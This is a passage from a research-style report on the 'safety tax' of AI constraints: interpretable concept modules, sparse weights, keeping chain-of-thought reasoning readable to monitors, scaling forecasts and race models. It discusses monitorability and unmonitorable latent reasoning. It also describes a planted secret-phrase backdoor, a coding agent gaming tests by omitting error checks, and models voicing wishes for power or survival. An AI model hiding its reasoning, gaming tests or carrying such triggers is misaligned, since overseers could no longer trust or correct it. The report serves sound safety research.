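The design partly addresses this, because the concepts' contributions add up to most of each token's score. But 32 ordinary layers produce h before the module receives it, and the module doesn't explain how. If those layers bias the model toward a company's shares for a hidden reason, the module might show only that the concept "finance" was active.

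The company's own tests give the critic some support, because the labels alone did not give people reliable control over the model. If a concept controls what the model writes, strengthening it inside the network should change the text. In Steerling-8B after pretraining, this failed for many less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active however much the researchers strengthened them. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better, scoring 1.16 out of 2 for combined relevance and fluency, compared with 1.02 for strengthening it inside the network. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to strengthened concepts, which raised that method's score to 1.15.

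### Keeping the reasoning in text

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A monitor, which may be a person or another model, can read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, because that can make the reasoning look better without improving the model's behaviour.

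Following this advice takes no extra compute and, for now, seems to be enough to keep reasoning readable. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitorability changed little over two of the company's large reinforcement-learning runs, and it rose in the early steps. Developers may still lose capability by choosing a model that is easier to monitor or by giving up forms of reasoning that nobody can read.

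#### The monitorability tax

OpenAI trained a family of models with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of about 100, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model writes before answering. It measured capability as the average pass rate on three hard tests in those subjects. To measure monitorability, it used 13 evaluations of how well a monitor could predict something about the model's behaviour. For example, a researcher might add a hint to a question and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer.

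A small model that reasons for longer can match a large model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a large model can do more of its reasoning inside the network before it writes each token. OpenAI calls the small model's extra inference compute a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for the capability a developer loses by spending the same compute on the small model instead of letting the large one reason for longer. It describes that loss as small but doesn't give a single figure for it, and the size depends on which two models a developer compares.

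Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a hypothetical model with 90 billion weights that writes 1,000 tokens uses 1.8 × 10^14 operations. If a model with 30 billion weights needs 4,500 tokens to do equally well, it uses 2.7 × 10^14, or 50% more.

Under compute-optimal training, the smaller model also needs only about a ninth of the training compute. If training the large model takes 1 unit of compute and answering users with it takes 2, the total is 3. Answering users with the small model takes 50% more, or 3 units, so its total is 0.11 + 3 = 3.11, which is only 4% higher. A developer who has already trained the large model can't recover that compute, so the full 50% increase applies. Users may also have to wait longer, which OpenAI did not take into account.

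OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tax could differ on other work. Another group's results suggest that it varies a lot. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between monitorability and capability. In one small model, Qwen3-4B, more capable versions were harder to monitor in maths but easier in code.

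#### What unreadable reasoning would gain

Written reasoning is slow because a model has to produce tokens one at a time. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) points out that it also makes reinforcement learning take more computing resources, because the training program has to handle long records. Latent reasoning avoids this by passing the network's internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. A developer who requires readable text gives up any capability that latent reasoning could add.

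Until recently, keeping a model's reasoning readable probably sacrificed no capability. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier latent methods, which reason in a model's internal states instead of in words, did worse than written reasoning in models with more than a billion weights, and that the gap widened as models grew. The paper's method, LOTUS, matches written reasoning at 3 billion weights and cuts the time spent reasoning by a factor of 2.5 to 6.9. If reasoning takes up 80% of the response time, the whole response arrives 1.9 to 3.2 times as fast.

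The saving in compute may be smaller, because LOTUS gains speed by working on many steps in parallel and repeating the process. Its reasoning is also partly readable. Fan and colleagues trained each hidden step to match a written one, and they could often translate the steps back into words. As with Guide Labs' labels, though, a good translation doesn't prove that the model relies on what the words mean.

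*LaTER* (2026) goes further and reports a gain in accuracy. Its model explores a problem in latent form, then switches to text to check the solution. It scored 80% on AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics competition, which was 10 points (three questions) above the version with only written reasoning, and it used 33% fewer tokens. The model also had extra fine-tuning on a new dataset, which may account for some of the gain. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) also reports a better balance of accuracy and efficiency than written reasoning.

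These results suggest that readable reasoning is now noticeably slower and perhaps a little less accurate, at least in small models. They are weak evidence about the largest models, where a modest gain in accuracy could matter more than speed.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The three constraints make different parts of the system readable.

| Constraint | What people can read | What they still can't read | Estimated cost |
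|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Individual connections in small circuits | Complex behaviour, which would need enormous circuits | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, for training and use |
| Concept module | Which concepts feed the final layer | The layers that choose the concepts, and the remainder | A small rise in loss, with no figure given |
| Written reasoning | The steps the model writes down | Everything inside the network | More inference compute, or a small loss of capability |

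Sparsity restricts every calculation in the network, the concept module restricts only the last one and leaves a way around it, and written reasoning restricts none of them. A constraint that exposes less of the network's computation should reduce capability less, and Guide Labs' test without the remainder shows this within a single design. Ranking the three by capability loss alone would therefore favour the one that reveals least.

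The difference between the two results looks larger than it is because they use different units. Gao and colleagues report a compute multiplier, while Guide Labs reports a gap in loss. If, as in Guide Labs' standard models, loss is proportional to C^(−0.060), where C is training compute, a hundredfold compute multiplier is equivalent to a 32% rise in loss, and a thousandfold multiplier to a 51% rise. These are still large increases. The conversion is only approximate, because Gao and colleagues trained on Python code and Guide Labs mostly on web text.

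The baselines also differ in maturity. Sparse networks run on chips and software designed for dense ones, so better tools could lower their multiplier somewhat. Written reasoning, by contrast, is the established method, and developers have put far more work into it than into latent reasoning, so current estimates of the capability lost by keeping reasoning written may be too low.

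## Do these costs shrink or grow as models get larger?

Researchers have measured most of these costs on models with fewer than 10 billion weights, but developers need to know the costs for much larger models. Whether the existing measurements can help predict them depends on how the capability gap between a constrained model and its baseline changes as compute grows.

### Four possible trends

Let R be the baseline's reducible loss at some amount of compute, and let R′ be the constrained model's reducible loss at the same compute. The compute multiplier is then

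m = (R′/R)^(1/α)

where α is the baseline's scaling exponent, set to 0.05 in these examples.

R′ may exceed R by a constant percentage. If it is always 2% higher, the multiplier is 1.49 at every size. A constraint that wastes a fixed share of training would have this effect. For example, if every third update to the weights achieved nothing, the constrained model would always need 1.5 times as much compute.

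R′ may instead stay a constant amount above R, as it would if the constraint hid something that models of every size need for certain predictions. With a gap of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.49 when R is 0.5 and 2.65 when R is 0.2. The multiplier rises slowly, because reducing R from 0.5 to 0.2 takes about 90 million times as much compute. But it has no upper limit, and once R drops below 0.01, no amount of compute will let the constrained model match the unconstrained one.

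The two models may also improve at different rates. If the constrained model's exponent is α′ and the models have equal loss at compute C₀, then

m = (C/C₀)^(1 − α′/α)

Suppose α′ is 0.048, α is 0.050, and the losses are equal at 10^18 operations. The multiplier is then 1.3 at 10^21 operations and 2.1 at 10^26. If α′ were larger than α, the multiplier would fall as models grew.

Finally, the constraint may depend on a resource other than compute, such as overseers' time. When that resource runs out, the constrained model stops improving while the baseline keeps improving. A baseline trained with the same fixed amount of compute then matches every larger constrained run, so the multiplier grows tenfold with each tenfold increase in the constrained run's compute.

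These trends can look much the same in small models. The table shows what each trend would imply at other sizes if researchers had measured a multiplier of 1.49 at 10^20 operations, where R is 0.5.

| Trend | m at 10^18 | m at 10^20 | m at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Constant amount | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| Different exponents, with equal loss at 10^18 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 4.88 |
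| Constant ratio until 10^20, then no improvement | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.5 million |

At 10^18 operations, the gaps under the first two trends differ by only 0.4% of reducible loss. Random variation between training runs could easily hide that. The last trend is identical to the first until the resource runs out.

Some overheads shrink as models get larger. Rathi and Radford labelled their training text with a classifier of 224 million weights. Running this classifier adds about 4% to the compute for a model with 1.8 billion weights, but only 0.07% for one with 100 billion. That assumes the same classifier is good enough for both. They point out that the compute needed to get reliable labels for a model of a given size is still an open question.

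### What the measurements fit

Guide Labs makes the clearest claim of a constant ratio. In its 2025 experiments, Guide Labs trained three sizes of each of its two model families, with and without the concept module. On logarithmic axes, the two versions' lines for loss against compute were nearly parallel, and their average scores on five benchmarks almost overlapped.

However, the company fitted those lines to total loss, with no term for the error E that compute can't remove. A fixed percentage of total loss gives a fixed multiplier only if total loss can keep falling toward zero. In the earlier example, with a total loss of 2.00 and E at 1.70, an extra 1% gives a multiplier of 3.6. A millionfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss to 0.15 and lowers total loss to 1.85. An extra 1% is then 12.3% of the reducible loss, and the multiplier is 10.2. So an apparently fixed percentage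 increase in total loss may behave more like a constant amount, and its multiplier would grow with compute.

Privacy noise is the best example of a resource running out, in this case people to contribute data. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a private model with a billion weights well could take about 10^23 operations, data from a billion people and a fairly generous ε of about 10. They also found that raising compute and the number of contributors together keeps reducing the noise, while raising either one alone soon brings little benefit.

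For most other constraints, the published data don't settle the trend.

| Constraint | Trend in lost capability | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Unclear, with no multipliers by size for the knowledge that should remain | 1.8 billion weights in a series of sizes, 6.9 billion at a single size |
| Gradient masking | Unknown, since the 6% slowdown comes from one size | 254 million weights |
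| Removable modules | Close to the baseline on general text at every size | 5 billion weights |
| Privacy noise | Saturates if ε and the number of contributors are fixed | 778 million weights, or 1 billion with VaultGemma |
| Sparse weights | Unknown, with a rough multiplier of 100 to 1,000 | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Concept module | A constant or shrinking percentage of total loss | About 10^20 operations with a baseline |
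| Written reasoning | Unknown, because the alternatives are still improving | 3 billion weights for a close match with hidden reasoning |
| Myopic training | Unknown | One model of undisclosed size |

Removable modules have the most encouraging results, but "close to the baseline" could still mean a multiplier of 1.1. Gao and colleagues got a better trade-off from wider sparse networks, but this doesn't show that the multiplier relative to a dense model falls.

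#### When safety changes too

These trends hold only if the constraint protects a large model as well as a small one. If protection improves with size, a developer can relax the constraint and recover some capability. If protection weakens with size, the developer has to tighten the constraint, and the capability loss will grow faster than an experiment at fixed strength would suggest.

Several results are encouraging. Shilov and colleagues measured falling leakage, and Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slowed the learning of medicine more in larger models, which they interpret as a smaller scaling exponent on that subject. The developer wants the filtered subject to have a smaller exponent than other subjects.

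Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that four measures of its concept module improved with compute: how well the module detects concepts, how well it separates labelled from discovered concepts, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how closely the learned concepts match their human labels. Forecasts from small models were close to Steerling-8B's results on three measures and too pessimistic on the fourth. None of the measures covers the layers that feed the module.

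Other results suggest the opposite. Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their filtered models on medical text, as an attacker might, until the models matched the unfiltered baseline. Larger models needed less of this text relative to their pretraining compute. Filtering was still harder to undo than unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion weights, the attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo token removal as to undo the unlearning method Rathi and Radford tested.

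They warn that filtering could become less effective again in very capable models. Such a model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful the model finds with a search tool. They recommend testing models with more than 7 billion weights.

### The tax that changed sign

The best-known evidence that a safety tax falls with size concerns preference training, which isn't a structural constraint. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that this training severely lowered small models' scores on a wide variety of tests. But after the training, models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights scored higher on zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no worked examples, and the same as before on few-shot tests, where it contains some. The paper calls the improvement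 an "alignment bonus".

The large models may have improved because the training helped them identify what kind of answer a question called for. Worked examples supply the same information, which would explain why the bonus disappeared on few-shot tests. In any case, a forecast based on the small models alone would have included a loss of capability that didn't occur in the large ones.

Later work has partly explained the tax but hasn't produced a general law for it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews evidence that the tax behaves like forgetting, and that averaging a model's weights from before and after the training reduces it. Canale's own experiments suggest that very small models still lose capability. When a model with 0.5 billion weights was trained to be more truthful or to give up risky attitudes, only one of six runs reached the target without losing more than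 two points on MMLU.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests adding synthetic text that encourages good behaviour to the pretraining data. It reports only a "marginal effect on general capabilities", but this doesn't show whether the effect would grow or shrink in larger models.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) also describes a tax that turns into a bonus, but uses the words for the relationship between two test scores. Amin compared how 63 base models, which have had no alignment training, scored on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Across eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, higher HellaSwag scores went with lower TruthfulQA scores (a correlation of −0.989). In large models from several other families, the two scores rose together. The size at which the relationship changed ranged from 0.12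 billion to 7 billion weights, and in some families trained on carefully chosen data, the relationship was never negative.

A correlation between two tests doesn't measure how much capability any safety method takes away. This one may also reflect TruthfulQA more than scale, because scores on other pairs of tests rose together at nearly every model size. Small models may do relatively well on TruthfulQA because they haven't learned the popular misconceptions it tests for and so can't repeat them.

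### How fast the work of correction grows

Canale measured how much training it takes to bring a model with N weights to a fixed safety target. The hypothesis is that, for each risk,

B(N) = a·N^k

where B is the compute needed for the correction. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, a k below 1 means that the correction takes a shrinking share of it. In compute-optimal training the budget grows roughly as N², so the threshold for k would be about 2.

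The first estimate comes from published data on spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, which other researchers had trained to resist adversarial attacks. In these attacks, a program searches for text that makes the classifier fail. The compute needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. This compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest.

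The comparison is slightly uneven because the smallest model had up to 60 rounds of training, against attacks that strengthened slowly, while the largest had up to 5. This probably inflated the small models' costs and made costs appear to grow more slowly with size than they did. The four smallest models were trained the same way, but their sizes span too narrow a range to give a useful estimate.

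For the other estimates, Canale trained small add-on networks for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. One target was the models' stated dispositions, such as whether a model chooses answers that express a wish for power, wealth or survival. The compute needed to make risky answers rare grew as N^0.48, where N is the number of weights, so a model 144 times as large needed about 11 times as much compute.

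For truthfulness, the compute scaled as N^(−0.05), which is practically flat. That result depends heavily on the target of at most 10% false answers. Before this training, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest had very little left to correct. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57. The same kind of check barely changed the result for dispositions.

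Two other risks show why a single exponent for "alignment" would be misleading. The exponent for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to classify. Canale also planted a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. A trainer who knew the phrase could remove the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples at every size. Without the phrase, 4,096 examples of safety training failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

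These results all come from corrective training on finished models. Canale states that the pilot measures the effort of correcting a model, not of building one, so its exponents can't be used to forecast the capability cost of filtering pretraining data or shortening an agent's optimisation horizon.

### Why small models can make growth look slow

One mathematical result from the same work does apply more widely. Suppose a cost is the sum of several parts, each with its own power law:

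F(N) = a₁·N^(k₁) + a₂·N^(k₂) + …

If every part is positive, the slope of F on logarithmic axes is an average of the exponents, weighted by each part's share of F. As N grows, the parts with the largest exponents make up more of F, so the slope can only rise. A straight line fitted to small models will therefore underestimate the cost for large ones.

Suppose a cost of 100 units consists of 99 units that grow as N^0.5 and 1 unit that grows as N^1.5, where N is model size. On a log-log plot, the cost initially rises with a slope of 0.51, and it reaches 345 units in a model ten times larger. Extending a straight line through these two points predicts a cost of about 14,000 units in a model 10,000 times larger than the first. The true figure is about a million, because the faster-growing part has risen from 1% of the cost to 99%.

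Canale's data show some signs of this. The exponent for dispositions was 0.48 over the whole range but 0.59 from 7 billion weights up. A curved fit gives a slope of 0.99 at 72 billion weights, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.33. So at the top of the range, the work of correction may be growing about as fast as model size, even though the overall exponent suggests much slower growth.

The concept module could have a similar problem. It takes up a large share of a small model's weights, but this handicap shrinks quickly as models grow. If the module also loses information, the effect of that loss might shrink much more slowly. Small models would mainly show the first effect, so a curve fitted to them would underestimate the gap in larger models.

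The result doesn't hold if one part of the cost is negative or levels off. Preference training, for example, had a lower cost in large models than researchers would have estimated from small ones. Researchers can't assume the error runs in a particular direction unless they know what makes up the cost.

### How to make a forecast that can fail

Forecasting the cost for larger models uses the same matched comparison as measuring the multiplier, but it needs a wide range of model sizes. Canale recommends at least five sizes over a hundredfold range, with the same data and recipe throughout. For myopic training, task length also has to vary.

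Researchers should also vary model size and the amount of data separately. When Guide Labs fitted its four interpretability measures to compute alone, the fits explained 49% to 75% of the variation, compared with 62% to 94% when it used separate terms for size and data. Two models trained with equal compute can evidently differ a good deal in how well a constraint works, depending on how the developer divided that compute between size and data.

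Researchers should leave the largest model size out of the fit. Before training at that size, they should publish a forecast of the constrained and unconstrained models' losses and the gap between them. For VaultGemma, the forecast covered only the constrained model's loss.

The held-out model size needs several runs. In Canale's sycophancy experiment, the single planned run at 72 billion weights took far more training than the fit to smaller models predicted, so the cost seemed to have started climbing steeply. Canale then added two runs with different seeds, and both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, in line with the prediction.

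Researchers should state the forecast's uncertainty at the size they care about, because it can be much larger than at the sizes they tested. Suppose they train one constrained model and one baseline at each of five sizes, evenly spaced from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. Suppose also that the measured gap varies randomly by 0.7% of reducible loss and that α is 0.05. Even if the true trend is a straight line on logarithmic axes, the 95% range for the multiplier at 10^26 operations extends a factor of 7.4 in each direction. For a forecast of 2.1, that range is about 0.3 to 16.

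Three pairs of models at each size would reduce that factor to 3.2. Keeping one pair at each size but spreading the five sizes from 10^18 to 10^22 operations would reduce it to 2.4. Widening the range of sizes therefore helps more here than adding seeds, though it takes far more compute. None of these figures includes the error from choosing the wrong trend, so the researchers should fit each plausible trend and report the whole spread of forecasts, including one in which some other resource runs out.

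Preregistration makes it harder to pick the most flattering trend afterwards. Canale registered the models, targets, analysis code and decision rules before looking at the results, and later listed every departure from the plan. The rules classified a risk only if its whole uncertainty interval, widened to account for multiple tests, was clearly on one side of the threshold or close to it. Otherwise, they labelled the risk "undetermined".

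A registered forecast for a structural constraint should also state what result would count as a failure. If the researchers predict a multiplier between 1.2 and 1.9 at the held-out size and measure 2.5, they should reject the trend they assumed. If they just added the new point and refit the same curve, they would repeat the mistake when predicting the cost for a larger model.

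## How does the size of the cost affect adoption?

A developer considering a constraint will want to know how far behind its rivals it would fall. Gradient masking would set it back about a week, and sparse weights two years or more. But delay is only part of the decision. Developers have left some constraints unused even though they need almost no extra compute, and in 2026 OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release.

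### From a multiplier to a delay

Under the delay formula given earlier, a constraint with a compute multiplier of m puts a developer ln m / ln g years behind, where g is the annual growth factor of effective compute (compute adjusted for better software).

Ten is a reasonable value for g. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. Older figures imply a slightly higher value. According to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, the compute used to train leading models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cites a further threefold gain each year from better algorithms. Multiplying the two gives about 16.

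The software part is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and says that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Progress may be even faster for a developer catching up with others. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

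| Compute multiplier | Delay at g = 10 | Delay at g = 16 | Delay at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 (gradient masking, general knowledge) | 9 days | 8 days | 5 days |
| 1.5 (illustration) | 64 days | 53 days | 36 days |
| 3 (strict Wikipedia filter, neighbouring subjects) | 5.7 months | 4.8 months | 3.2 months |
| 100 (sparse weights, low estimate) | 2.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 (sparse weights, high estimate) | 3.0 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

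Whether a delay matters depends on how close the competitors are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. At g = 10, three months of progress equals a multiplier of 10^0.25, or about 1.8. The leading closed developer could therefore accept a multiplier of 1.5 and stay about a month ahead of Kimi. It might still lose its lead to another closed developer, because the gaps between closed developers are probably smaller.

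A constant multiplier delays every model by the same amount, so the developer doesn't fall further behind each year. If the multiplier grows with scale, the lag can keep growing too. The recent acceleration that Cotra and colleagues analysed suggests that the rate of progress, g, may not be constant either. Faster progress shortens the delay, but rivals also achieve more per day.

### A race with a safety tax

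How much capability a developer will give up for safety also depends on its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

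In this model, complete safety always takes 1 point off a team's score. This safety tax matters less when μ is larger, because capabilities vary more widely. Halving the tax therefore has the same effect as doubling μ.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose s = 0.5, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises that chance to 51%. Winning is worth 0.5 on average, because half of all wins end in disaster, so the gain is 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra 1% chance of disaster, which is a loss of 0.005. The two cancel, so neither team wants to move. In general, the teams settle at

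s = μ/(e·n)

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to four examples.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half the safety tax (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
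| Two teams, half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A lower tax reduces the risk in every column. Teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Moving from private to public knowledge can raise the risk (from 33% to 42% in the second row) or lower it (from 56% to 42% in the third). This is relevant to OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining losses, which Pachocki concedes gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

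The model may be too pessimistic about close races. *Information in risky technology races* points out that leading AI companies regularly publish results on capabilities and still invest heavily in safety. In its revised model, which adds uncertainty about how the technology will develop, even moderate uncertainty leads teams that know they are close to avoid a race to the bottom, because the likely gain isn't worth the risk of an accident.

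### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can't respond by building something more dangerous when safety requires giving up less capability, but real developers can. Economists call this response risk compensation, and the standard example is a driver who goes faster because the car has become safer.

*Notes on risk compensation* works through the case of a single AI developer. Let S be the amount of safety work that others have done and C the capability the developer chooses. In the simplest version, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where e is now the usual mathematical constant, 2.718. The developer maximises

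(C + k)·e^(−C/S)

Here k is the value of life without AI, on a scale where a catastrophe is worth 0. For each unit, a small increase in C raises the first factor by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the second by a proportion 1/S. The best choice of C makes these proportions equal, so C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. The table sets k to 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Same chance if C can't exceed 3 |
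|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

If the developer had kept C at 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 would have raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 61% to 78%. But the safety work makes added capability less risky, so the developer triples C, and the chance falls to 47%.

The last column is more realistic, because a developer can gain only so much from extra capability at any given time. Aeroplanes are a similar case. Early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular, since hardly anyone would fly if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. *Notes on risk compensation* takes no position on whether the effect is large for AI, but suggests that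 RLHF may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

Competition gives developers another reason to use a safety gain to improve performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains how this happens in the safety-performance trade-off model by Robert Trager and four co-authors. A safety breakthrough lets every company build the same system with less risk, or a better-performing one with the same risk as before. If they all choose better performance to keep up with one another, the whole safety gain can disappear.

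The exception is a company already at its performance boundary, where any further gain in performance is prohibitively expensive. Such a company can't trade the breakthrough for performance, so the risk falls. A small reduction in the safety tax may therefore do the most good at companies that care least about safety, because they are more likely to be at the boundary already. Total risk can even rise above its original level, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, also finds that risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of safer technology when the competitors aren't yet deploying the riskiest kinds.

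A structural constraint could have this effect too. A developer that filters text about biological weapons out of its training data might decide it is now safe to let anyone download the model. If the filter works less well than the developer thinks, the public could end up less safe than if the developer had skipped the filter and kept the model behind its own monitoring.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that capability research increases a reasonable developer's safety budget if extra usefulness brings diminishing returns. A developer whose model is already good enough for most customers gives up less by making it safer.

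### Cheaper compute and subsidies

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, build the safety tax directly into a race. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety, and p is performance, which determines the developer's chance of winning. This time s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. θ is the safety tax. If it is above zero, a more capable system needs more safety compute to stay equally safe.

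Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer starting at s = 9, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, quadruples both amounts of compute. Its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 4^(α − θβ). With θ = 0.5, the factor is 1.41 and the chance rises to 92.7%. With θ = 1, the chance stays at 90%. With θ = 1.5, the factor is 0.71 and the chance falls to 86.4%.

In the full model, developers can also change how they divide their compute, but the threshold is the same. For identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Better software makes effective compute cheaper every year, so if θ is high, technical progress alone would lead developers to build more dangerous systems. The trend in a constraint's multiplier therefore matters as well as its current size. There are too few measurements of structural constraints to estimate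 θ.

Governments could also subsidise one developer's compute. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often reduces safety, because the rival takes more risks to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model at many parameter values rather than proving them. The result for large subsidies also assumes that a developer values performance only for winning the race. A company that wants better AI sooner for other reasons might spend the subsidy on performance instead of safety.

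### Which constraints developers use

Large developers commonly filter their pretraining data. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, a pair of models released for download in 2025, describes a filter for hazardous biological knowledge that the company had already used for GPT-4o. This fits the delay formula, because filtering adds little compute and mainly weakens the model in a few neighbouring subjects. A safety filter also suits existing practice, since developers already discard low-quality text.

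Differentially private pretraining has stayed small, and the largest open example is VaultGemma, with a billion weights. The small scale is also unsurprising, because with a fixed set of contributors, no amount of compute makes a private model as capable as an ordinary one. Google uses private training in its Gboard keyboard, where the model can be small and the benefit of protecting what people type on their phones is obvious to them. Sparse networks remain a research tool, as we would expect if they delay capabilities by two or three years.

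MONA doesn't fit the formula, which leaves out the capability lost and the work of providing good approval. MONA adds almost no compute, yet Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025. Redwood Research's article on trade-offs says that lost usefulness is an important predictor of a safety measure's political feasibility, but may account for less than half of it.

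Keeping reasoning free from training pressure is an easier constraint for developers to accept, because they meet it by leaving something out. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it wrote that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences into the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor that reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment*, an OpenAI paper from that December, reports that the company avoided applying direct pressure to the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

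These statements describe how OpenAI trained particular models and are weaker than a promise about future ones. They also do not rule out supervised fine-tuning on examples of written reasoning, which *Deliberative Alignment* uses. Developers generally accept this practice, but some safety researchers doubt that anyone has shown it to be harmless when the misbehaviour is subtle and spread over many actions. A developer could therefore follow the rule as written and still make its models harder to monitor.

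Broader promises have mostly concerned how companies are run. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the companies also agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Such standards could in principle cover training methods, and auditors could check whether a company had trained against its models' reasoning.

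### Faults that users notice

A developer with no interest in long-term safety might still adopt a constraint because it makes the product better. Suppose ordinary training teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because programs run slightly faster without them. The programs pass their tests but fail later, when customers are using them. The developer may blame each failure on the difficulty of anticipating everything and never connect it to the training method. If the same agent trained with MONA wrote code that failed less often, the developer could see the improvement without understanding why ordinary training had gone wrong.

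A developer may prefer to patch faults one at a time because each patch takes less work than switching to MONA. When customers complain about missing error checks, for example, the developer can penalise that fault and keep the rest of its training unchanged. If the switch takes 60 days of work and a typical patch takes three, patching takes less total work until the twentieth fault. But the first attempt at MONA will probably go badly, because the developer won't yet know how to produce good approval for its own tasks. If it waits until the faults are serious enough to justify the switch, it may not have time to learn.

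However, patches only fix known faults, and a more capable agent may hide its shortcuts better. Patches also leave the incentive in place, so the agent can find a new shortcut after each one. How the constraint compares with patching therefore depends on how many faults share a cause, which a developer can't know without trying the constraint. Outside researchers could help by testing MONA on realistic tasks in advance, which would show how much it reduces capability and make switching easier. These tests would be most persuasive for faults that customers already complain about, and much less persuasive for dangers that appear only in future systems.

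### What developers accepted in 2026

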